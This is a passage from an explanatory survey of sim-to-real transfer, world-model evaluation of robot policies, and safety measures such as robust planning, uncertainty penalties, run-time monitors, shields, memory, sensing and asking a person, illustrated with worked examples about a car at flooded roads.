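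In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one target position after another. The real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row when the simulation was randomised during training, and a median of zero when it was not. A year later OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It finished 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest. The A1, a four-legged robot trained only in simulation, walked over sand, mud and tall grass, but it got down a set of steps on a hiking trail in just 70% of trials.

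Aljalbout and colleagues report that by 2025 these methods had produced four-legged robots that cross very rough ground, two-legged robots that walk, and racing drones that beat human champions. Progress with robotic hands has been harder. Aljalbout and colleagues name inaccurate simulation of contact as a key cause of the gap between simulation and reality, especially in manipulation. It makes sense that contact errors matter most for robots that handle objects.

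Athletic movements in humanoids have shown the limits of domain randomisation. In *ASAP* (2025), He and colleagues trained a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, to imitate human jumps and kicks. They recorded the real robot's movements and fitted a network that corrects the actions sent to the simulator so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. Training the policy further in this corrected simulator gave more accurate movements than domain randomisation did. For the real robot, they corrected only the ankles, partly because a mechanical linkage there is hard to model. No friction or mass setting can make up for a missing linkage, so this part of the gap between simulator and robot looks like misspecification. Collecting the data overheated the motors and damaged two robots.

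### Measuring the gap in a latent space

It would be useful to know how wrong a simulator is before sending a robot out. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure this with a learned code. One encoder turns each simulated state into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each real state. A third network $m$ translates real codes into simulated ones. It starts out changing nothing, so the distance it learns to move the codes serves as a measure of the gap:

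$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \big\| m(p^{\text{real}}(o)) - p^{\text{real}}(o) \big\|,$$

where $p^{\text{real}}$ is the real encoder and the average runs over recorded observations $o$. The idea is that a robot on snow and a robot on dry ground may receive identical readings but need different codes, because they will move differently.

Both of Lin and Sun's environments were versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and no physical robot was used. They created the gap between the environments by changing gravity or the length of the torso or thighs. A policy with a return of 11,810 in the standard version lost 2% to 4% of that return after a 5% change. Doubling gravity cut the return to 1,693, doubling thigh length cut it to 4,006, and doubling torso length cut it to 4,802.

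The measured distance generally grew with the size of the change, but it isn't a reliable gauge. The same doubling of thigh length gave a distance of 6.3 with one set of recorded data and 385 with another. With the second set, a 5% change in thigh length gave a distance of 13.4 and a 10% change only 0.8. Doubling gravity did the most harm to a transferred policy, but it gave the smallest distance of the three doublings with the second set.

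In Lin and Sun's training tests, an agent that used only one set of recordings from the "real" runner reached a return of 8,376. Adding a simulator whose gravity was 5% off raised the return to 10,967, while adding one with doubled gravity lowered it to 5,228. The shared code raised the return with doubled gravity to 6,060, still worse than using no simulator, and lowered the return with the 5% error to 9,867. Lin and Sun picked the best policy of each run partly by its score in the "real" environment, a problem already noted for Ni and colleagues' offline tests.

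### Testing robot policies in learned world models

With a video world model, developers don't have to write down the physics of objects such as sponges and shoelaces. A developer gives the model a picture of the scene, the policy chooses an action, the model generates the next few images, and the policy responds to those. A person or another AI model then judges whether the robot succeeded. Companies that build simulators for driverless cars use models in the same way.

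Whether the predictions are any good depends on what the developer wants from them. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that such tests are useful for ranking policies even though predicted and real success rates don't always match. A standard measure of ranking errors looks at each policy $i$, finds the pair it belongs to that the model ranks in the wrong order by the widest real margin, and averages these margins:

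$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \,\big|R_i - R_j\big| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}].$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate. If three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%, and the model ranks the last two in the wrong order, the score is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3.3 percentage points.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports one of the largest comparisons of a world model's predictions with real robot trials. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the company's Veo video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see, and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials in total. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on familiar tasks but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar clutter would harm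 the best policy least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most.

Other models err in the opposite direction, making tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this for three policies when it compared its model with reality, and *GroundedDream*, as noted earlier, found it mostly for weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared its baseline model with a physics simulator. The line that best fits the model's predictions is $0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the success rate in the simulator. A perfect policy therefore gets about the right score, but one that always fails appears to succeed 9% of the time, because the model generates successful endings for failed grasps. The paper's method cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1.

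Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that a single world model both underestimated and overestimated how often a policy succeeded. They compared the model's predictions with results from a physics simulator, using a policy that had supplied some of the model's training data. On one set of tasks, the policy succeeded 91% of the time, but the model predicted 69%. They then added random noise to the policy's actions, which made its behavior less like the training data. With a little noise, the policy succeeded 9% of the time, but the model predicted 50%.

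Quevedo and colleagues say that the model preserves the ranking of policies, but this holds only within each experiment, not between the two. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the original policy actually succeeded 67% of the time, but the model predicted 42% for it and 50% for the noisy version. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of 15 points on the 50%, but a developer who picked the policy with the higher prediction would have picked the one that almost always failed, which is a case of model exploitation with only two candidates.

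Generating images in fewer steps saves time but can make rankings wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some models reversed the real order of two well-known policies when they generated images in only two steps. The judge can also introduce errors. In about 100 trials inside *RoboWorld* (2026), an AI judge's scores averaged about one point higher than a person's.

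*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports the 0.98 mentioned at the start. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found far lower correlations when they compared five policies on one task at a time, over 20 simulated tasks. The best of seven world models averaged 0.60, and two averaged below zero. Running the reference simulator twice gave 0.94, so chance explains little of the shortfall. Differences between easy and hard tasks can't raise a correlation computed within a single task, so this test is more demanding, and probably fairer for a developer choosing a policy for a particular job.

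### Failures that the models miss

A developer concerned with safety needs to know how a robot fails and what makes it fail. The world models that Zhang and colleagues tested predicted both poorly. Even for the model that best predicted success, the correlation between predicted and actual stages of failure was only 0.05. In one task, 66% of a policy's attempts failed when it tried to grasp a small block. One model predicted 6%, with most failures occurring when the policy placed the blocks, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong skill.

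Zhang and colleagues also found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change made a policy's success rate fall sharply. In 95% of comparisons, the world models underestimated the drop. In the starkest example, a policy always handled a bottle at one angle but never after a further 20-degree turn. Four of the seven models predicted that the turn would help, one predicted no effect, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points instead of 100.

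One reason world models wrongly predict success is that they learn mainly from robots that succeed. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was given instructions in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but generated a flawless video of the robot lifting it. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error with a real robot arm that moves a cup. The researchers altered successful action sequences partway through, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and ran them on the robot to confirm that they failed. In 65 of 71 confirmed failures, the model's predicted ending was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure somewhat overstates how often the model predicts success, since in a later test of 15 failures it classed 13 predictions as successes, while human raters saw success in eight.

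Xu and colleagues also prove why such data are not enough. Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation $x$, given by a rule $\pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x, a)$ that takes the action into account, there is another,

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

that ignores the action and fits the data exactly as well. Nothing in the data tells the model that letting go of the cup matters. This is underspecification in its purest form, and the repair supports the diagnosis. They kept the network and its training objective and added spoiled sequences with their real outcomes. On new examples, predictions that looked like success fell from 27 of 30 failures to 10.

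The type of failure in the training data mattered a lot. In simulation, 140 spoiled copies of successful attempts taught a model to separate success from failure about nine times as well as 140 ordinary failures did. This may be because each spoiled copy starts with the same moves as a success, but the two sets also differed in other ways. Better prediction did not always improve control. One repaired model, which both chooses the robot's actions and predicts their results, became more sensitive to bad actions but opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts instead of 28.

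These errors matter more when a safety filter, such as the program that lifted the pan of hot wax, relies on a world model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that a filter trained inside a world model has blind spots wherever that model is wrong. For example, if the model predicts that a bad grip will hold, nothing triggers the filter.

World models can still be used to find real dangers. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into pictures of a table and ran the best policy in the resulting videos. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for the block. It also closed a laptop, as instructed, with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard. The team then staged both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. This is a very good use of a simulator, because finding such behaviour in a video injures nobody. However, the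 team doesn't report how many dangers the search missed.

Both of these mistakes were visible from the direction the arm was moving. Hazards that depend on what happens after contact, such as a grip crushing an object, are a harder test of a world model. The Veo model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and its episodes last only eight seconds. In *RoboWorld*, scenes usually stay stable until the robot touches an object, which may then change shape or fall apart.

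## Which repairs fit which fault

The direct repair for an underspecified model is data of a new kind, and for a misspecified one it is a richer model class, often with new sensors. Developers can't always make these repairs, because collecting the data may be dangerous and nobody can add a variable they haven't thought of. Most safety methods therefore leave the model as it is and try to limit the damage its errors do, and how well they work depends on which fault the model has.

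### Planning for the worst model in a set

An ordinary planner relies on one transition model. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set of models $\mathcal{P}$, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy that earns the most under whichever model in the set is worst for it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the equation for the value of each state:

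$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

This robust Bellman equation is the ordinary one with a minimum added. A program can solve it the usual way, by starting with a guess at $v$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

The car that estimates a separate risk for each kind of weather has trained only in light rain. Suppose its designers allow any risk from 0 to 2% after heavy rain. Planning for the worst case, the car assumes a 2% risk, which gives driving through an expected reward of −1.02, so it reroutes. After light rain it still drives through. Both choices are right, even though the car's data can't distinguish model A from model B.

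This works only if the set contains the true risk. If the designers had allowed only risks of 0 to 0.5%, the car would have driven through in all weather, just as it would after training in a simulator with that range.

Grand-Clément sets the general result as an exercise. Suppose that designers build the set from random data, and let $z^*$ be the worst-case return of the policy they choose. Whenever the true model $P^0$ is in the set, the true return can't be lower than the minimum over the set, so

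$$\Pr\big(\text{true return} \ge z^*\big) \;\ge\; \Pr\big(P^0 \in \mathcal{P}\big).$$

A set that contains the truth 95% of the time therefore gives a guarantee that holds at least 95% of the time.

If the model class is misspecified, the data no longer support that 95% confidence level. Suppose the car whose model ignores rain has crossed standing water 1,000 times in the first region and found it deep once. A standard 95% confidence interval for the one risk it uses for all weather runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Planning for 0.56%, the car drives through and expects an average of at least 0.44 per encounter, but in the wetter region it averages −0.01. More data from the first region would make its expectation even less accurate there, because the interval would narrow around 0.1%.

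The designers could widen the interval by hand to include 2%. The rain-blind car would then always reroute, which is safe but gives up every harmless crossing after light rain. Worst-case planning is therefore most useful for an underspecified model whose possible versions the designers can list.

It can also be needlessly pessimistic. For the robust equation to give the best policy, the set must include all mixtures of its members and be *rectangular*, which means that the transitions out of each state can vary independently of the others. Imagine a route that crosses ten flooded roads. One of them has a 5% risk of deep water, the others have none, and nobody knows which is which. Ignoring discounting, and assuming the car can carry on after hitting deep water, the route earns 9 × 1 + (1 − 101 × 0.05) = 4.95 wherever the bad road is. A rectangular set has to allow for all ten roads being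 bad at once, which gives −40.5, so the robust policy is to stay at home. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the general problem.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Listing possible models is hard when the model is a large neural network. A cheaper approach is to train several copies and lower the agent's reward wherever the copies seem unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained a policy inside a learned model with the reward

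$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the error in the model's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, then no policy's penalised return in the model exceeds its true return. Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi,$$

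where $J$ is the true return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the model. The agent can therefore match any good policy that stays where the model is reliable.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption about $u$, since nobody knows the true error. In practice, each copy predicts a spread of outcomes as well as an average, and MOPO sets $u$ to the largest spread that any copy predicts. Yu and colleagues admit that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

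The penalty still raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, compared with an otherwise similar method without it. In another task, a simulated runner had to learn to jump from recordings of ordinary running. It scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without, while the best recorded attempt scored 1,809. The one dataset where the penalty lowered the score came from a one-legged hopper and included many good attempts. MOPO scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for imitating the data.

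Many later methods instead measure *disagreement*, the spread between the copies' average predictions. Ni and colleagues describe a disagreement penalty as a softer version of planning for the worst model. Their own agent has no penalty and uses disagreement only to decide when to stop an imagined trajectory. This lets it plan for hundreds of steps where the copies' predictions agree, rather than stopping at a fixed limit such as the safe horizon described earlier. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOPO's estimate and trains a range of policies, from cautious to bold. It notes that the estimate may not match the true dynamics when the data cover few situations.

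Penalising disagreement between models helps in the standing-water example. Suppose the designers train five copies of the model that has a separate risk for each kind of weather, using only data from light rain. All five copies predict a risk of 0 after light rain. Their predictions for heavy rain depend on their random starting values, and happen to be 0, 0, 0, 1% and 2%. The average is 0.6%, which gives driving through an expected reward of 0.394. The standard deviation is 0.8%, or 0.808 in units of reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised reward is 0.394 − 0.808 = −0.414, so the car correctly reroutes, whereas it would have driven through if it had used the average alone.

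Copies of the rain-blind model would make nearly the same predictions. If each of five copies trained on 100,000 crossings in the first region, their estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01%. The penalty would therefore be about 0.01, and the car would drive through in any weather. Raising $\lambda$ wouldn't help, because a penalty large enough to stop the car after heavy rain would also stop it after light rain.

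### When the copies agree and are wrong

Shared errors can also hide underspecification. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested a world model that predicts how a T-shaped block will move when a simulated robot pushes it. They trained three copies, then made the floor slippery partway through 200 trials, so that the block slid on instead of stopping. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement between the copies fell to 0.77 times normal. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary trials would have gone off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement by 13%.

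This happened because the copies used the block's position in past images but ignored its movement. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with repeats of the latest one, which removed all evidence of movement, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. All the training data came from a floor with one level of friction. On that floor, the block stops when the robot stops pushing, so a model that ignores movement predicts about as well as one that uses it.

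Khan and Šiljak think training on several levels of friction would very likely fix this failure. If so, the model was underspecified, and all three copies had learned the same wrong version. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that the data leave something undetermined, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they don't. The copies had much less training than the published model they were based on, which might affect how far they disagree, but the published model ignored movement too.

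Disagreement is most reliable in familiar situations. *Nothing to Disagree About* reports that disagreement ranked errors fairly well one step ahead on the normal floor, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 at 15 steps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error when actions resembled those of a trained policy, and 0.027 when they were random. This is a serious weakness because an optimiser searching for a model's errors will often try unfamiliar actions.

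Disagreement can rank errors well and still have the wrong scale. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a released world model of a four-legged robot that uses disagreement as a penalty. Over 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correctly scaled estimate. One reason was that the software gave every copy the average of all the copies' predictions at each step, so the copies could not drift apart as errors built up. Letting each copy continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. A larger $\lambda$ can make up for an estimate that is always too small by the same factor, but in this model the shortfall grew with the number of steps. Singh did not train a policy, so it is unclear how much harm this does.

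### Uncertainty about the model and risk of collision

A model can also be uncertain about things that aren't dangerous, and certain about things that are. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, studied this with a simulated robot that has to cross a ten-metre square containing eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot sees with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. At each step a planner compares 50 sequences of ten actions in a learned model. Wang kept the model and planner the same and added different penalties to the planner's cost, with 200 matched trials for each. The share of trials that ended in a collision was:

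| Penalty based on | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the model's predictions | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| A classifier trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to a collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Predicted distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The correlation between the model's uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, apparently because the model could predict an obstacle's path well once the robot had seen it. Avoiding uncertainty therefore does not keep a planner away from obstacles whose paths the model can predict.

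In Wang's experiment, the rest of the planner's cost covered only the distance to the goal and the effort of moving, so only the uncertainty penalty discouraged collisions. MOPO instead uses uncertainty to correct a reward that already includes the known dangers. Wang's experiment is good evidence that uncertainty can't replace a collision cost, but it doesn't test whether adding an uncertainty penalty to a collision cost is useful.

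The other signals also had an advantage. The distance penalty used a map of the obstacles' current positions, so its success partly shows that a robot can avoid obstacles when it knows where they are. Wang describes the classifier's inputs as the robot's own position, heading, speed and action. That description may be incomplete. The obstacles were in new random places in every trial, yet the classifier told collisions from safe steps almost perfectly, and it is hard to see how it could do so without information about the obstacles.

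The evidence that the uncertainty penalty increased collisions is weak. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, which is 16 more collisions in 200 trials. If the two sets of trials were independent and the penalty had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. The trials were matched, so a paired test would be better, but Wang reports one only for the comparison between the uncertainty penalty and the classifier. Wang also doesn't say which of the study's four models had the 26% rate, and none of them has that rate in the main comparison.

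The venue is another reason for some caution. Wang presented *Learning from World Feedback* at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), not in the main conference. The workshop's *call for papers* describes double-blind review but calls its proceedings "non-archival", so acceptance doesn't count as formal publication. According to ICML's *RLxF* page, the workshop argues for training signals that come from the world, which is also Wang's conclusion. The finding is plausible, but it needs a replication in which the planner already has a penalty for collisions.

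Uncertainty can be a useful warning if it is about the danger itself. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a robot estimated the probability of a collision and its uncertainty about that probability. It moved slowly in unfamiliar places and sped up as it gained confidence, which reduced dangerous collisions during training. The researchers tested the method on a real quadcopter and a radio-controlled car.

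### Monitors that compare predictions with outcomes

Copies of a model can all make the same error, so a run-time monitor compares the model's predictions with what happened. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery trials, disagreement among the copies fell, but the gap between the predicted and observed images roughly doubled.

One way to build a monitor is as a series of bets against the model. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each observation $o_t$, it multiplies its stake by the ratio of the probability under some rival model $q$ to the probability under the agent's model $p$:

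$$W_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{q(o_t)}{p(o_t)}.$$

If the agent's model is right, these bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A monitor that sounds an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

Suppose the rain-blind car moves to the wetter region and still estimates the risk of deep water at 0.1%, while the monitor correctly bets that it's 1%. Each deep crossing multiplies the stake by 10, and each shallow one by about 0.991. The stake can't reach 20 until the car has driven into deep water at least twice, and on average it takes at least 213 crossings. This makes the monitor a bad way to discover that a car drives into floods, though it's reasonable for faults that do little harm, such as a delivery robot misjudging how long doors take to open.

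Better evidence makes the monitor faster. If it uses rainfall records and bets on a risk of 2% after heavy rain, the average detection time falls, though it is still at least 146 crossings. The rainfall records would also help identify the missing variable. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of evidence and the choice of bets as the two main decisions in designing a monitor. They prove that, in the long run, their monitors detect a wrong model as fast as any in a broad class, and they report much shorter delays than existing monitors in experiments.

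Like the training checks, this kind of monitor can't reveal errors about actions the agent never takes, such as crossing, for a car that always reroutes.

A monitor's false alarms can waste more time than its correct alarms save. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors for robots that follow written instructions, where each alarm makes the robot stop and start again. Even an ideal monitor that caught every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%. To see why the limit is so low, suppose 3% of attempts fail, and a false alarm wastes as much time as a correct one saves. The alarms then save time overall only if they interrupt fewer than 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1%, of the attempts that would have succeeded. The limit would be much higher if failures injured people, because each correct alarm would then prevent far more harm.

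Combining monitors can help. *Physical AI* describes tests on mobile robots in which two kinds of monitor together found 18% more failures than either did alone. It also points out that a monitor that predicts failures needs a learned model of the dynamics, so it may have the same faults as the model it is checking.

### Shields built from a partial model

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to disaster. A common design needs only a list of possible transitions, without their probabilities, rather than a full world model. If the agent can't see the full state, the shield tracks every state the agent might be in and blocks any action that could be disastrous in at least one of them.

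In the earlier example, the robot in the row of four cells ended up with a badly wrong belief because its model gave moves a 90% chance of going the intended way, when the true figure was 50%. This error wouldn't affect a shield, which uses only the list of cells the robot could be in. After one move east without seeing the goal, that list is cells 1, 2 and 4 with either figure.

The shield is safe when its model has the wrong probabilities, but not when the model leaves out a possible outcome. Suppose that in the model, moves always go the intended way. After a move out of cell 1, the shield will rule out the possibility that the robot is still there. If the only drop is on the south side of cell 1, the shield will then allow the robot to step south. But if moves actually go the intended way only 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that the robot is still in cell 1, next to the drop.

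The same applies to the flooded road. A shield whose model says that water can be deep only after heavy rain will block every crossing after heavy rain and allow every crossing after light rain. It will fail when a burst water main floods the road on a dry day. It will also block crossings after heavy rain where the risk is only 0.5% and driving through would earn 0.495 on average.

Developers can train a shield's model on data, but the shield then depends on training choices, as any learned model does. For example, the program that guarded the pan of hot wax usually failed with an ordinary camera until its world model was also trained to predict infrared images.

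A monitor can check the shield's assumptions while the system runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for barrier certificates, functions meant to prove that a system can't get from a safe state to an unsafe one. Its monitor collects evidence against the certificate, with a limit on the probability of a false alarm, and can trigger a backup action when the evidence is strong enough.

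The backup action must also be safe. Stopping is a sensible default for a delivery robot, but it can be dangerous on a fast road, and pulling over was the wrong response when a Cruise taxi had a woman underneath it. A shield that misclassifies the situation may replace a safe action with a harmful one.

### Memory and measurements

If an agent lacks a fact that its history contains, the repair is to give it memory. An example from Grand-Clément shows how much memory can help even when planning for the worst case. In simplified form, an agent chooses between two buttons. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to a room with no reward, and the agent returns to the buttons after each visit. It doesn't know which button leads to which room, but each button always leads to the same one.

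An agent without memory can do no better than press a button at random every time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its worst-case return is 2.37. An agent with memory can press one button at random, see whether it gives a reward, and then always press the one that does. Its worst-case return is 4.29, and an agent that knew the right button from the start would get 4.74.

However, the benefit of memory depends on the uncertainty set. Suppose the designers also allow for a world in which each button leads to either room with equal probability. In that world, nothing the agent learns can help it, and no policy earns more than 2.37. Since this is now the worst case, memory no longer improves the guarantee. A designer who widens the set to be safe may therefore remove the agent's reason to learn. Domain randomisation with memory avoids this by training for the average case, but only across conditions the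 simulator can produce.

When nothing in the agent's history reveals the missing fact, the agent may be able to measure it. Suppose the car has a depth gauge that never mistakes shallow water for deep but misses 5% of deep water. After heavy rain, when the risk is 2%, the car drives through only if the gauge reads "shallow". The average reward, before any cost of using the gauge, is

$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 0.88,$$

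compared with 0 for rerouting. Measuring is also far safer than learning about the water by driving into it.

But the car now depends on its model of the gauge. If muddy water makes the gauge miss 60% of deep cases, and the car still assumes 5%, the same rule averages 0.98 − 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = −0.22. The car would have done better to reroute without measuring. The car no longer has to guess the depth, but the gauge may have a fault that the car doesn't know about. This is usually an improvement, because the designers can test the gauge in muddy water before release.

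### Asking a person

A person may know something the agent's model leaves out, or may understand the situation better. The blind-spot experiments described earlier showed that occasional help can prevent much of the loss, but the hard part is getting the agent to ask at the right time.

Suppose a car can ask someone who sees how deep the water is and always answers correctly, but asking reduces its reward by 0.2. A car that correctly estimates the risk at 2% after heavy rain would reroute and earn 0 without the answer. With the answer, it earns 0.98 on average before the deduction, so it asks. The rain-blind car estimates the risk at 0.1% and calculates that the answer would raise its average reward from 0.899 to 0.999. That gain of 0.1 is less than the deduction, so it drives through without asking. After heavy rain, the answer would actually have raised its average reward from −1.02 to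 0.98, a gain ten times the deduction.

An agent that uses its own model to decide when to ask a person will therefore not ask about the errors it is most confident in. If designers know where the model is weak, they can avoid this with a fixed rule, such as asking at every flooded road after a weather warning. People also make mistakes. In Austin, the remote worker wrongly told the Waymo that the school bus had no active signals. Asking also takes time, which the Uber car in Tempe didn't have by the time its software detected the danger.

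### Matching the repair to the fault

Several of these repairs work well together because they miss different errors. For example, a depth gauge doesn't share the error of the model that ignores rain, but a second copy of that model does.

| Fault | Useful repair | What the repair leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified model whose possible versions the designers can list | Planning for the worst model in the set | Versions outside the set, and reward lost to excessive caution |
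| Underspecified model whose copies disagree | Uncertainty penalty, then new data where the copies disagree | Gaps that every copy fills in the same way |
| Underspecified model, where a simulator can produce the missing conditions | Domain randomisation, with memory so that the policy can adapt | Conditions and mechanisms that the simulator can't produce |
| Misspecified model that leaves out a known variable | A sensor for the variable, a richer model class, and data in which the variable changes | Variables that nobody has thought of |
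| Misspecified model with an unknown error | Monitor that compares predictions with outcomes | The failures that happen before the alarm, and actions that the agent never takes |
| Wrong probabilities in a model that includes every possible transition | Shield that blocks any action that could be disastrous | Transitions missing from the shield's own model, and unsafe backup actions |
| Hidden state that leaves a trace in the agent's history | Memory | Facts that leave no trace, and memories that are out of date |
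| Hidden state that the agent can measure | Measuring before acting | Errors in the agent's model of its sensor |
| Doubt that the agent recognises and a person can settle | Asking | Confident errors, wrong answers and emergencies |
| Danger missing from the planner's objective | A cost based on sensors or past accidents | Dangers that the sensors don't detect and that have not yet caused an accident |
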